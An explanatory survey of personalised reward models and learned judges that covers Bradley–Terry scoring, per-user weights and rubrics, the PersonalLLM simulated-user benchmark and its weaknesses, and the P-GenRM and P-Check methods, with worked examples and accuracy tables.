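# Grading personalised AI answers with a learned judge

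## How a personalised reward model grades an answer

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can adapt the tone, length or content of its answers to the person asking, based on their job, past questions or stated wishes. Only that person can say for certain whether the change helped, but asking real users is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second model to grade the answers. A reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer, usually by giving each answer a number. In a personalised reward model, the number also depends on who the answer is for. The wider term "learned judge" covers any model that grades answers, including a general language model that follows written grading instructions.

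Two people, Ana and Ben, ask "How does a mortgage work?" Ana is about to buy her first flat and wants four plain sentences. Ben is an accountant and wants the repayment formula with a worked schedule. No single ranking of a short, plain answer and a long, technical one is right for both of them.

### Learning a score from pairs

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard recipe for a reward model that ignores the user. Engineers start from a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a question x and an answer y into a single number, r(x, y). They then collect comparisons: someone reads two answers to the same question and picks one. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the numbers to the picks:

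P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer two points ahead has an 88% chance. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. That penalty is 0.13 when the chosen answer was two points ahead and 2.13 when it was two points behind, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly change its parameters most.

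The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the scale has no fixed zero. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores two answers to one question at 101 and 100, and two answers to another at 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, yet the rejected answer to the first question scores 99 points higher than the preferred answer to the second. A raw score of 100 therefore means nothing by itself, and it is unsafe to average raw scores over many questions, or to compare Ana's average with Ben's, unless something in the training has fixed the scale.

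### Adding the user

An ordinary reward model pools everyone's comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for chance variation in people's choices but not for consistent disagreement between people, so it treats that disagreement as noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. The shared model gives the two answers nearly the same score, which suits neither user.

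The repair is to let the score depend on the user u:

P(a preferred to b, for user u) = sigmoid(r(x, a, u) − r(x, b, u))

Suppose the model rates each answer about mortgages on plainness and technical depth, and gives each user two weights that add up to 1. Ana's weights are 0.8 for plainness and 0.2 for technical depth, and Ben's are 0.2 for plainness and 0.8 for technical depth. An answer's score for a user is the sum of its two ratings, each multiplied by that user's weight.

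| Answer | Plainness | Technical depth | Score for Ana | Score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Long and technical | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

For Ana, the short answer scores 1.4 points higher than the other answer, which the sigmoid converts to an 80% chance that she picks it. For Ben, it scores 0.4 points lower, which gives a 40% chance. A shared model trained on equal numbers of verdicts from Ana and Ben would give the short answer about a 60% chance for both, so it would always favour that answer, even though Ben is more likely to pick the other one.

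### Three ways to bring in the user

Ana's and Ben's weights are a small example of a learned vector, a list of numbers that represents one user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) summarises LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues that represents users this way. A language model with frozen parameters turns each question and answer into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Training on all users' comparisons then finds a handful of shared directions in that space and each user's weights on them. The directions have no labels, and the example above uses the names "plainness" and "technical depth" only for convenience. For a new user, the method keeps the shared directions and fits only the weights, so a few comparisons are enough to start with.

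Weights estimated from only a few comparisons can also mislead. Lee and colleagues point out that this scheme gives equally definite weights to someone whose choices all lean one way and someone whose choices are mixed. They instead represent each user as a probability distribution over possible preferences, so uncertain estimates have less influence on training.

The profile can instead go into the judge's prompt as text. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) give a language model a description of a person, a question and two answers, and instruct it to choose the answer that person would prefer. The description may include demographics, the person's own account of themselves or any other recorded information. This method needs no training, but it is weak when the description leaves out relevant information, a problem Dong and colleagues call persona sparsity.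 For example, a judge that knows only that someone is a doctor has little basis for predicting which drinks that person likes.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, build the reward model's prompt from the user's past choices. A language model guesses which of two answers the user picked and explains why, and the method discards the explanations for wrong guesses. The model then writes a short persona of the user from the remaining explanations. Finally, the method adds a few of the user's past choices as examples, choosing the set that best predicts the user's other choices.

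The test used comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and included only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. The judge being tested, Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B, ranked 56.7% of pairs correctly without any user information, 53.7% with only a persona (a written description of the user), 62.0% with only examples of the user's past choices, and 62.0% with both. The margins of error are about four points either way. The examples were apparently the useful part for this model, and the persona added nothing to them, although a smaller judge seemed to gain from the persona.

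The remaining approach turns the profile into a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. Ben's rubric for the mortgage question might be that the answer gives the repayment formula and a schedule of payments, and doesn't define interest. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, compared rubrics with raw profiles. When they pasted users' past questions into the prompts of existing reward models, the models became less accurate than they were with no profile. Those models had been trained only on questions and answers, and a user's past questions are not an explicit description of what they want from the new answer. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model, called a planner, to read the history and the new question and write the criteria. With the planner's rubric in place of the history, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better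 than they had with no profile. A person can also read a rubric and object to it. But the planner may write the wrong criteria, and the judge can then misgrade an answer even if it applies them carefully.

### Numbers and written verdicts

Reward models also differ in what they produce. A scalar reward model takes one answer at a time and returns a number. A generative reward model takes two answers together and states in text which is better, often after some reasoning. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes these from "LLM-as-a-judge", the practice of prompting a language model to compare two answers without training it for the task.

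*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the extra computation that reasoning requires as substantial. Written verdicts can also depend on which answer comes first in the prompt, so Ma and colleagues shuffled the order. The verdicts can also form a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Scores from a scalar model cannot do this, because numbers have an order.

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one model of each kind from the same small language model on the same comparisons. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs, but most of that lead disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for training another model, which requires graded scores. The usual workaround uses the probability that the generative model assigns to the verdict "A" as a score. But once the model has reasoned to a verdict, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, so it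 barely distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one. Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model compare many answers with each other and counting each answer's wins.

### What the scores are for

The most common test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer the user preferred. Random guessing gives 50%. A correct ranking counts the same whether the two scores differ by 0.01 or by 5.

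It also mixes personal taste with taste that everybody shares. On ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, Xu and colleagues found that a reward model with no knowledge of the user ranked 80.3% of pairs correctly for people whose earlier votes were in the training data. LoRe, which has a vector for each user, reached 81.3%, and their own personalised method reached 83.0%, with results varying by two or three points from run to run. Other voters evidently liked most of what those voters liked. An accuracy of 80% is therefore poor evidence of personalisation unless one knows how a model that ignores the user scores on the same test. The choice of pairs matters just as much. Ryan and colleagues report far lower figures from the same website, partly because they kept only the contentious pairs.

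To calculate a win rate, two systems answer the same questions and a judge picks the better answer to each. The win rate is the share of comparisons that one system wins. The user has not ranked these answers, so the win rate does not measure whether the user would agree with the judge.

A reward model's scores can also steer what a language model writes. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N candidate answers and the reward model keeps the one with the highest score; Ma and colleagues used 16 candidates. For Ben, the 16 drafts on mortgages might include two with a repayment schedule, and a good personalised reward model would select one of those two. A bad one would select a draft it overrates, and the more drafts there are, the more likely it is that one will be badly overrated. In training, the reward model scores answers and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that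 high-scoring answers become more likely. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, argue that doing this separately for each user takes too many resources at scale. They study a less demanding method, reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model scores possible next words while the language model writes the answer. If the same reward model both steers the answers and computes their win rate, the evaluation is circular.

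### Whose verdict, and a verdict on what

How far to trust any of these numbers depends on the judge's reliability and validity. Reliability means the judge gives the same verdict when asked again, or agrees with other judges. Validity means the verdict measures what it is supposed to, which here is what the user wants. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes both ideas from measurement theory in psychology and the social sciences, where validity is a matter of degree and depends on how the score is used.

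A judge can be consistent yet miss changes that should alter its verdict. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They tested how well seven language-model judges could tell whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits to the claims changed only the wording and which changed how far the claim reached. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

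The test used for scientific claims is easy to apply to personal taste. We can keep the two mortgage answers fixed, replace Ana's profile with Ben's, and check whether the verdict changes. A judge that ignores profiles would pass every consistency test but fail this one. Repeating the grading would not reveal self-preference either, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers, because the same error can recur each time. Agreement with human labels is better evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, because Chen and colleagues could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public label sets from surface features of the text alone.

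When answers are personalised, it matters who labels them. Dong and colleagues call a judgement first-person when it comes from the person the answer was personalised for, and third-person when it comes from someone else working from a description of that person. A model with Ben's profile in its prompt and a paid annotator reading the same profile both make third-person judgements. If they agree, it may only be because they made the same guess about accountants like Ben.

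The user's own judgement is the standard to aim for, but it is also inconsistent. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people rated and ranked four models after talking to them, and the top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials. A judge that occasionally missed a user's top-ranked model would therefore do no worse than the user's own ratings.

Checking a third-person judge requires data that pairs each person's profile with their own ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Each rating links to a profile of the person's demographics, values and wishes for how an AI should behave. The sample leans white, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers.

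## Simulated users made of reward models: PersonalLLM

Ratings from 1,500 people, like those in PRISM, take a long time to collect, and researchers can't easily ask the same people to rate new answers. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that uses simulated users instead. Each user is a formula that combines the scores of ten existing reward models, so it can rate any answer at any time. These users aren't based on real people, unlike other simulated users, which start from a real person's profile, and learned user vectors, which usually come from people's choices.

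Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 users to test whether personalised reward models do worse for users with unusual tastes.

### Building a user from ten scores

Zollo and colleagues drew 10,402 open-ended prompts from public collections of requests to chatbots. Eight leading language models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each answered every prompt. The researchers wanted eight good answers about which people might reasonably differ, whereas most preference data pairs a good answer with a clearly worse one. Ten publicly available reward models then scored every answer.

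A user is a list of ten weights that add up to 1, none of them negative. The user's score for answer y to prompt x is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores:

R(x, y) = w₁·r₁(x, y) + w₂·r₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀·r₁₀(x, y)

Ana's and Ben's scores in the mortgage example had the same form, but their weights applied to qualities such as plainness. PersonalLLM draws its weights at random and applies them to whole reward models. For example, with three reward models instead of ten, user 1 could have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on models A, B and C, and user 2 could have weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

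| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Score for user 1 | Score for user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Long and technical | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The benchmark records that user 1 prefers the short answer and user 2 prefers the long one. Each simulated user would make the same choice every time, which a real person might not.

The formula doesn't put the reward models' scores on a common scale, and this can change which answer a user prefers. Suppose model B gave scores of 10 and 30 instead of 1 and 3. It would still rank the answers the same way, but user 1's totals would become 4.3 and 6.8, and user 1 would switch to the long answer despite giving B only a fifth of the weight.

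### What alpha changes

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random fractions that add up to 1. Each reward model gets a weight of 0.1 on average. The parameter α controls how much the weights vary around that average. Each weight has a variance of 0.09 / (10α + 1).

When alpha is large, the variance is close to zero, so every user weights the ten models about equally and all users prefer the same answers. In the three-model example, equal weights give the short answer 2.0 and the long one 1.67, so everyone picks the short one. When alpha is close to zero, one model gets nearly all of a user's weight, so each user is practically a copy of one reward model. At alpha = 0.001, the largest weight averages more than 99%.

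Zollo and colleagues used α = 0.05 in their personalisation experiments. They warned that users cluster tightly around the ten reward models if α is too low, which they already saw at 0.01. Later studies lowered α to 0.001. *LoRe* (2025), which introduced the user-vector method of that name, simulated 2,000 users at this value and labelled it "very diverse". Lee and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also used it. Users disagree more at this setting, but the 2,000 users have only about ten distinct tastes among them.

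It also makes the "unseen" users less new than they sound. Lee and colleagues trained on 1,000 users and tested on those and another 1,000, but nearly every new user follows a reward model that about 100 of the training users also follow. A method only has to identify which of ten models a user follows. Four well-chosen comparisons could be enough, since four yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16 cases. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses eight public reward models directly as the users in one experiment, without mixing them.

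### How different the users are

To check that their users disagree, Zollo and colleagues had populations of 1,000 users pick the best of the eight answers to each test prompt. One answer won a majority of the votes on only about half of the prompts. On roughly 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight answers were some user's favourite. As one would expect, users disagreed more on prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where". They tended to like educational answers and dislike very formal ones, though to different degrees, and had no uniform preference for long answers or bulleted lists.

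PersonalLLM compares these users with ones made by persona prompting, which puts a written profile in the judge's prompt. The 500 profiles came from PersonaHub, a public collection. The persona users agreed with each other far more than the mixtures of reward models did. A majority of them chose the same answer on close to 90% of prompts, and five or more answers got at least one vote on only about 30%. As a group, they also strongly favoured answers from four of the eight models, while the mixtures of reward models spread their votes more evenly.

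This comparison is weaker evidence against persona prompting than it looks, because a single reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3, scored the answers for all 500 personas. That model, which is also one of the ten in the mixtures, may have made little use of the persona descriptions, much as the reward models in Ma and colleagues' tests had trouble using users' past questions. If so, the scores for the 500 personas mostly reflected that model's general preferences, and a judge better at using profiles might have distinguished between the personas.

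Variety is also easy to produce, since ten models that scored answers at random would disagree even more than these do. The check shows that the benchmark poses a real personalisation problem, but not that its simulated users differ in the ways people do.

Zollo and colleagues compared the simulated users with the US public using OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from the public. They measured how closely the two groups' spreads of answers matched on each question, where 1 is a perfect match. The simulated users scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. The lead was sometimes small. For white respondents, the simulated users scored 0.832 and ada, a small, early OpenAI model, scored 0.817. The measure is also calculated separately for each question, so a simulated population could have the right mix of opinions on every question even if each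 of its members held a combination of views that no real person holds.

Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble people. They compare the benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They argue that telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task, but that methods that improved at it also improved in real applications.

### What a high score proves

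When a judge mispredicts a real person's choice, the judge may be wrong or the person may have chosen carelessly. In PersonalLLM, the formula determines each simulated user's choice, so a misprediction is the judge's error. Researchers can also test every method on identical users at little cost.

Knowing the formula also allows some experiments that would otherwise be impossible. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that are given a user's past choices in the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those histories, and kept only swaps after which every simulated user who fitted the new history would prefer the opposite answer to the test question, a condition nobody could check with real people. Across PersonalLLM and two other sets of constructed users, the models kept their original prediction in about 86% of cases,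 even though the right answer had reversed. The models did better with the examples in the prompt, but mostly failed to register which answers the user had liked.

Zhao and colleagues also relied on this exact knowledge. They gave each of their 100 users 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing, each between the user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. They measured how often the other 99 users agreed with each user's choices, and called the 15% of users with the least agreement the minority. An ordinary reward model ranked 87.9% of pairs correctly for the majority but only 56.7% for the minority. PAFO, which trains a specialist model for each group and then teaches a single model to match them, reached 91.1% for the majority and 75.0% for the minority. One earlier personalised method ranked only 34.0% of pairs correctly for the minority, well below the 50% expected by chance,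 so it was presumably predicting the majority's choices for them.

At α = 0.001, about ten of the 100 users follow each reward model. The minority, the 15 users with the least support, therefore probably follow one or two reward models whose scores differ from the rest. The experiment is good evidence that common preferences can crowd out rare ones in training, which could easily happen with people too. It doesn't show how large the gap would be for people, because an "unusual taste" here may only reflect a reward model with odd scores.

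Scores on PersonalLLM also depend heavily on how researchers set it up:

| Study | Simulated users | Accuracy when ignoring the user | Accuracy of the best personalised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2,000 | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100 | 83.2% | 88.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 120 | 48.8–50.0% | 61.3–62.5% |

Lee and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, paired each user's best and worst answers. The reward models evidently agree on most of these pairs, so a judge can get them right without knowing anything about the user. In Wang and colleagues' version, a shared model did no better than guessing, although one of the language models they used was about the same size as Lee and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues' pairs apparently split the users almost evenly, so an accuracy of 62% on them reflects more personalisation than 95% does in the first row.

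Lee and colleagues also tested their method on real people's preferences, using the same small language model. The method's accuracy fell from 95.3% on PersonalLLM to 61.8% on PRISM and 62.9% on a set of human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Its lead over a model that ignores the user shrank from 4.9 points to 1.7 and 2.0. Some of the drop is because people are inconsistent and PRISM has far fewer comparisons per user.

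The ranking of the methods also changed. LoRe did 1.4 points worse than the shared model on PersonalLLM, but 1.8 points better on the Reddit summaries when each annotator supplied 100 training comparisons. Lee and colleagues' own method came first on all three datasets, which gives the ImageNet comparison some support. But a researcher who rejected LoRe because of its PersonalLLM result would have missed a method that helps with real people.

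### Tastes and errors the models share

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so if all ten reward models prefer one answer to another, every possible user does too. If the mortgage example had a third answer that was friendly and confident but got the interest wrong, and models A, B and C all gave it a 4, every user would score it 4, whatever their weights, and prefer it to both correct answers. Drawing more users would not produce one who disagreed, and a personalised judge that made the same error would get full marks. Likewise, if none of the ten models' scores depend on whether an answer uses British or American mortgage terms, no simulated user can prefer one to the other.

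A related problem is that the benchmark probably counts some of the reward models' mistakes as differences in users' taste. Each reward model's score consists of a part that all ten models share and that model's own departure from it. The shared part, including any errors, enters every user's score in full, so users differ only in how they weight the departures. Developers generally train reward models to predict what people in general prefer, so some of those departures are probably mistakes.

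The ten models are not independent of one another, though it is hard to know how much they share. Their names show that three are based on the language model Mistral, two on Gemma and two on Pythia. Two publishers supplied three models each.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how sharing a base model affects reward models. They trained five base language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several candidate answers and the others to score that pick. Reward models from the same base scored it higher than those from other bases did, which suggests that sharing a base leads reward models to overrate the same answers.

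Averaging reward models built from different base models worked better than averaging ones built from the same base model, which supports PersonalLLM's mixed selection. But some errors remained even then, because all the reward models made them. Language models trained on the averaged scores wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, in general, independent errors cancel out as the number of reward models grows, but a bias they share remains.

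Reward models built on the same base model can also inherit its values. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. A model based on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "love", and one based on Llama to variants of "freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The choice of base model explained just over a quarter of the variation in how much the models' word rankings differed.

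Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found the same pattern across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models favoured words about achievement, and Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. They also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma bases, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons or more removed most of the gap, but a published pair of models trained by a different method on over 630,000 comparisons still had a large one.

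These experiments used one-word answers, while PersonalLLM's answers are several paragraphs long, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The base model also accounted for only just over a quarter of the variation between models. A direct test would be to have people rate PersonalLLM's eight answers to each prompt and count how often all ten reward models favour one that most people reject.

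## Reward models that write criteria for each user: P-GenRM and P-Check

In PersonalLLM, a set of weights determines which answer a simulated user prefers, but the weights give no reason that a person could check. Two personalised reward models from 2026 write out their reasons before scoring. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, trains a model to write a new rubric for each user and question and then apply it. *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) leaves the judge unchanged and trains a small second model to write checklists for it. Both start from pairs of answers that users chose between, while the planner that Ma and colleagues trained for a similar job reads users' past questions.

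### How P-GenRM scores an answer

P-GenRM receives a new question, two candidate answers and three of the user's past choices, each with the preferred and the rejected answer. It can also take the user's stated preferences, such as a wish for brief answers. The model first describes the parts of the user's persona that matter for the question. It then derives criteria from this persona and gives them percentage weights that add up to 100. For each answer, it assigns a score from 1 to 10 on every criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. It chooses the answer with the higher total.

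One user asked for music recommendations in one conversation and asked in another whether people are really responsible for their immoral actions. For the music question, P-GenRM gave 30% of the weight to helpfulness and specific detail, 20% to accuracy and 15% to clear writing, and split the rest among creativity, breadth, values and safety. For the moral question, it dropped creativity and breadth and gave 15% to philosophical engagement.

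The rubric for the moral question gives "values alignment and tone" a weight of only 5%, which is inconsistent with the written analysis, according to which this user cares more about values when the topic is ethical.

### Three stages of training

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 users' past choices and stated preferences, and used it to generate complete evaluations in the format above. They filtered these, presumably by discarding the ones that picked the wrong answer, and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to imitate the rest.

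In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several evaluations of the same pair, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model now sees only a few past choices and has to infer the user's preferences from them. Its reward has two parts:

reward = 0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × correctness

Correctness is 1 if the user's preferred answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. For coverage, another language model rates from 0 to 1 how well the evaluation reflects the user's stated preferences. An evaluation that picks the right answer but misses all of these preferences earns 1.0, more than the 0.5 earned by covering them all but picking the wrong answer. For users who had stated no preferences, coverage measures agreement with preferences that a language model inferred from their choices.

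The third stage is a curriculum that gradually raises the share of hard pairs. It rewards correctness only.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for coverage only | 69.1% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for correctness only | 70.2% | 62.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for both | 71.1% | 63.8% |
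| All three stages | 72.7% | 65.3% |

The standard errors are about two points on Chatbot Arena and under one point on PRISM. Adding the coverage reward to the correctness reward raised accuracy by only about one point. The model therefore picks the right answer almost as often when its criteria aren't checked during reinforcement learning, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the criteria are the user's own.

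### Averaging rubrics and borrowing from similar users

A rubric inferred from three choices may be a fluke, so P-GenRM can write several for the same user and average the scores. It can also borrow from similar users. Zhang and colleagues sorted the model's written analyses of users into 50 clusters, then adjusted the centre of each cluster so that it helped to predict its members' choices. For a new user, P-GenRM finds the nearest centre, selects the most similar users and scores the answers according to their preferences too:

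final score = average over the user's own rubrics + average over the similar users' rubrics

Half of the final score therefore reflects other people's tastes. If Ben has made only a few choices, the choices of people who also like technical answers can help predict what Ben would prefer, but wherever Ben's tastes differ from theirs, they make the score less accurate.

Using sixteen rubrics written for the user and eight borrowed from similar users raised accuracy to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. Thirty-two rubrics for the user alone did almost as well, at 75.6% and 67.7%, so borrowing mainly saved computation. Borrowing sixteen instead of eight reduced accuracy to slightly below that of a single rubric. Averaging across rubrics makes the score more reliable, but all the rubrics for the user are based on the same three choices and may misread them in the same way.

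### How much of P-GenRM's accuracy is personal

The test uses the contentious pairs that Ryan and colleagues selected from the data of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM users. Various chatbots wrote the answers, and the labels are the users' own choices between them.

P-GenRM beat the untrained Llama model by 16 points on Chatbot Arena and 13 on PRISM, but much of that lead did not come from personalisation. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size, trained on the same population without regard to who was choosing, reached 67.2% on Chatbot Arena and 63.3% on PRISM. P-GenRM beat that model by 5.5 and 2.1 points. In the 70-billion-parameter versions, the leads were 2.3 and 2.8 points. Three earlier personalised reward models scored 57% to 58% at the smaller size, well below the ordinary one.

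P-GenRM also needs enough history. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice and 64.6% with two, both lower than the ordinary reward model's. Accuracy rose to 72.7% with three choices and did not improve with a fourth.

Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, a set of StackExchange questions that comes without rated answers. Six language models wrote answers, and three models graded them against criteria drawn from each asker's own account of what they wanted. Two of the graders, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written answers, so they graded their own work. Zhang and colleagues then measured how closely each reward model's ranking of the six writers matched the graders' ranking. Averaged over three subject areas, P-GenRM's rank correlation was 0.638, against 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, a far larger model. With six writers, the correlation in each area can only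 change in steps of 0.057, so P-GenRM's lead amounts to a net difference of one step in one area, which is too little to establish that it is better.

### P-Check, from history to verdict

P-Check adds a checklist generator, based on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, to an ordinary language-model judge. GPT-4o-mini first summarises the user's past choices. The generator reads the summary and the new question, but not the candidate answers, and writes a list of criteria. It labels each one essential, important or optional, and notes which part of the summary or question supports it. The judge marks each answer from 1 to 10 on every criterion. An answer's score is the sum of its marks, weighted 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

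Seo and Lee describe a user whose past choices favoured concrete facts, historical context and well-organised answers. The user wrote that Guns N' Roses was their favourite band and asked for something interesting about it. One answer was a bulleted overview of the band's career, and the other was mostly about the song "November Rain".

| Label | Criterion | Career overview | "November Rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
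| Essential | Gives several distinct facts | 8 | 3 |
| Essential | Covers the band's influence and place in rock | 6 | 1 |
| Important | Covers various aspects, such as style and achievements | 8 | 7 |
| Important | Has a clear structure | 9 | 2 |
| Important | Encourages further discussion | 2 | 1 |
| Optional | Sounds confident | 9 | 7 |
| | Weighted total | 30.0 | 13.1 |

The user had also preferred the overview. But the checklist has no criterion for whether the facts are true, even though the summary describes a preference for factual information. The overview gives the year the band formed as 1987 instead of 1985, and the total score doesn't reflect this error.

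### How P-Check learns which criteria matter

To make training examples, Seo and Lee gave GPT-4o-mini a user's summary, a question, and the preferred and rejected answers, and had it write a checklist of criteria that the preferred answer meets and the rejected one doesn't. They kept a checklist only if a Llama judge using it picked the preferred answer.

These criteria can still be about general quality, because a rejected answer may just be bad. Seo and Lee therefore found three users whose preferences were as far as possible from the target user's, and had GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model answer the same question for those users. They combined these answers with the rejected one to form a contrast set. A criterion gets weight if it keeps the contrast set's scores well below the preferred answer's.

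Suppose Ben's checklist for the mortgage question has three criteria. The preferred answer's marks total 25 and the contrast set's average marks total 15, a ratio of 0.60. A criterion's weight depends on how much this ratio rises when the criterion is removed.

| Criterion | Preferred answer | Contrast set, average | Ratio without this criterion | Change | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
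| Gives the repayment formula | 9 | 3 | 12/16 = 0.75 | +0.15 | 76% |
| Includes a payment schedule | 8 | 4 | 11/17 = 0.65 | +0.05 | 24% |
| Is polite | 8 | 8 | 7/17 = 0.41 | −0.19 | 0% |

Without the formula criterion, the other answers score much closer to Ben's preferred one, so that criterion gets most of the weight. Politeness gets no weight because all the answers are equally polite. Seo and Lee turned such weights into the three labels and trained the generator to write both the criteria and their labels from the summary and question alone.

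GPT-4o and Qwen3 wrote three of the four answers in each contrast set, while another chatbot usually wrote the preferred one. A criterion could therefore gain weight by detecting the style of GPT-4o or Qwen3 rather than anything the user dislikes. Seo and Lee used two models to reduce this risk, but both models' styles may still differ from the preferred answer in the same way.

### P-Check's accuracy

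Seo and Lee trained the generator only on PRISM users and tested it on new users from three sources: the contentious PRISM pairs, the contentious Chatbot Arena pairs, and BESPOKE, a benchmark they helped build, which has ratings of answers on several aspects of personalisation. All rows below use a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
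| Judge with the user's history | 52.8% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Judge with free-form reasoning from a trained model | 55.5% | 55.8% | 61.4% |
| Trained reward model with SynthesizeMe's personas and examples | 62.7% | 56.4% | 50.5% |
| Judge with P-Check | 65.1% | 61.6% | 75.5% |
| P-Check without other users' answers | 63.5% | 59.6% | 72.2% |
| P-Check without weighting | 60.0% | 58.5% | 66.7% |

The model that produced the free-form reasoning was trained on the same summaries, questions and pairs as P-Check's generator. The unweighted checklist did better than that reasoning on all three sources, so separate criteria seem to help on their own. Weighting added another three to nine points. The same small generator also helped much larger judges, raising GPT-4o from 58.9% to 64.8% on PRISM and from 60.1% to 69.4% on Chatbot Arena.

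The comparison doesn't include an ordinary reward model that ignores the user. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model, and it scored 63.3% on PRISM, so P-Check's advantage over it there may be only about two points, though the two studies' test conditions differ. P-GenRM's higher accuracy on Chatbot Arena doesn't show that it is the better method, because its training included data from that site.

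### Who wrote the answers and who graded them

The main tests used people's own choices or separate ratings to determine which answer was right. The evidence that the reward models can improve another model's answers is less direct.

| | P-GenRM | P-Check |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers in the PRISM and Chatbot Arena tests | Various chatbots | Various chatbots |
| Who chose between them | The users | The users |
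| Who wrote the criteria used in training | o3, then P-GenRM itself | GPT-4o-mini |
| Who scored those criteria or evaluations | An unnamed language model, for coverage | Llama 3.1 8B, for weights |
| Which models the reward steered | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini |
| Who graded the steered answers | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | BESPOKE's own evaluator, and word overlap with reference answers |

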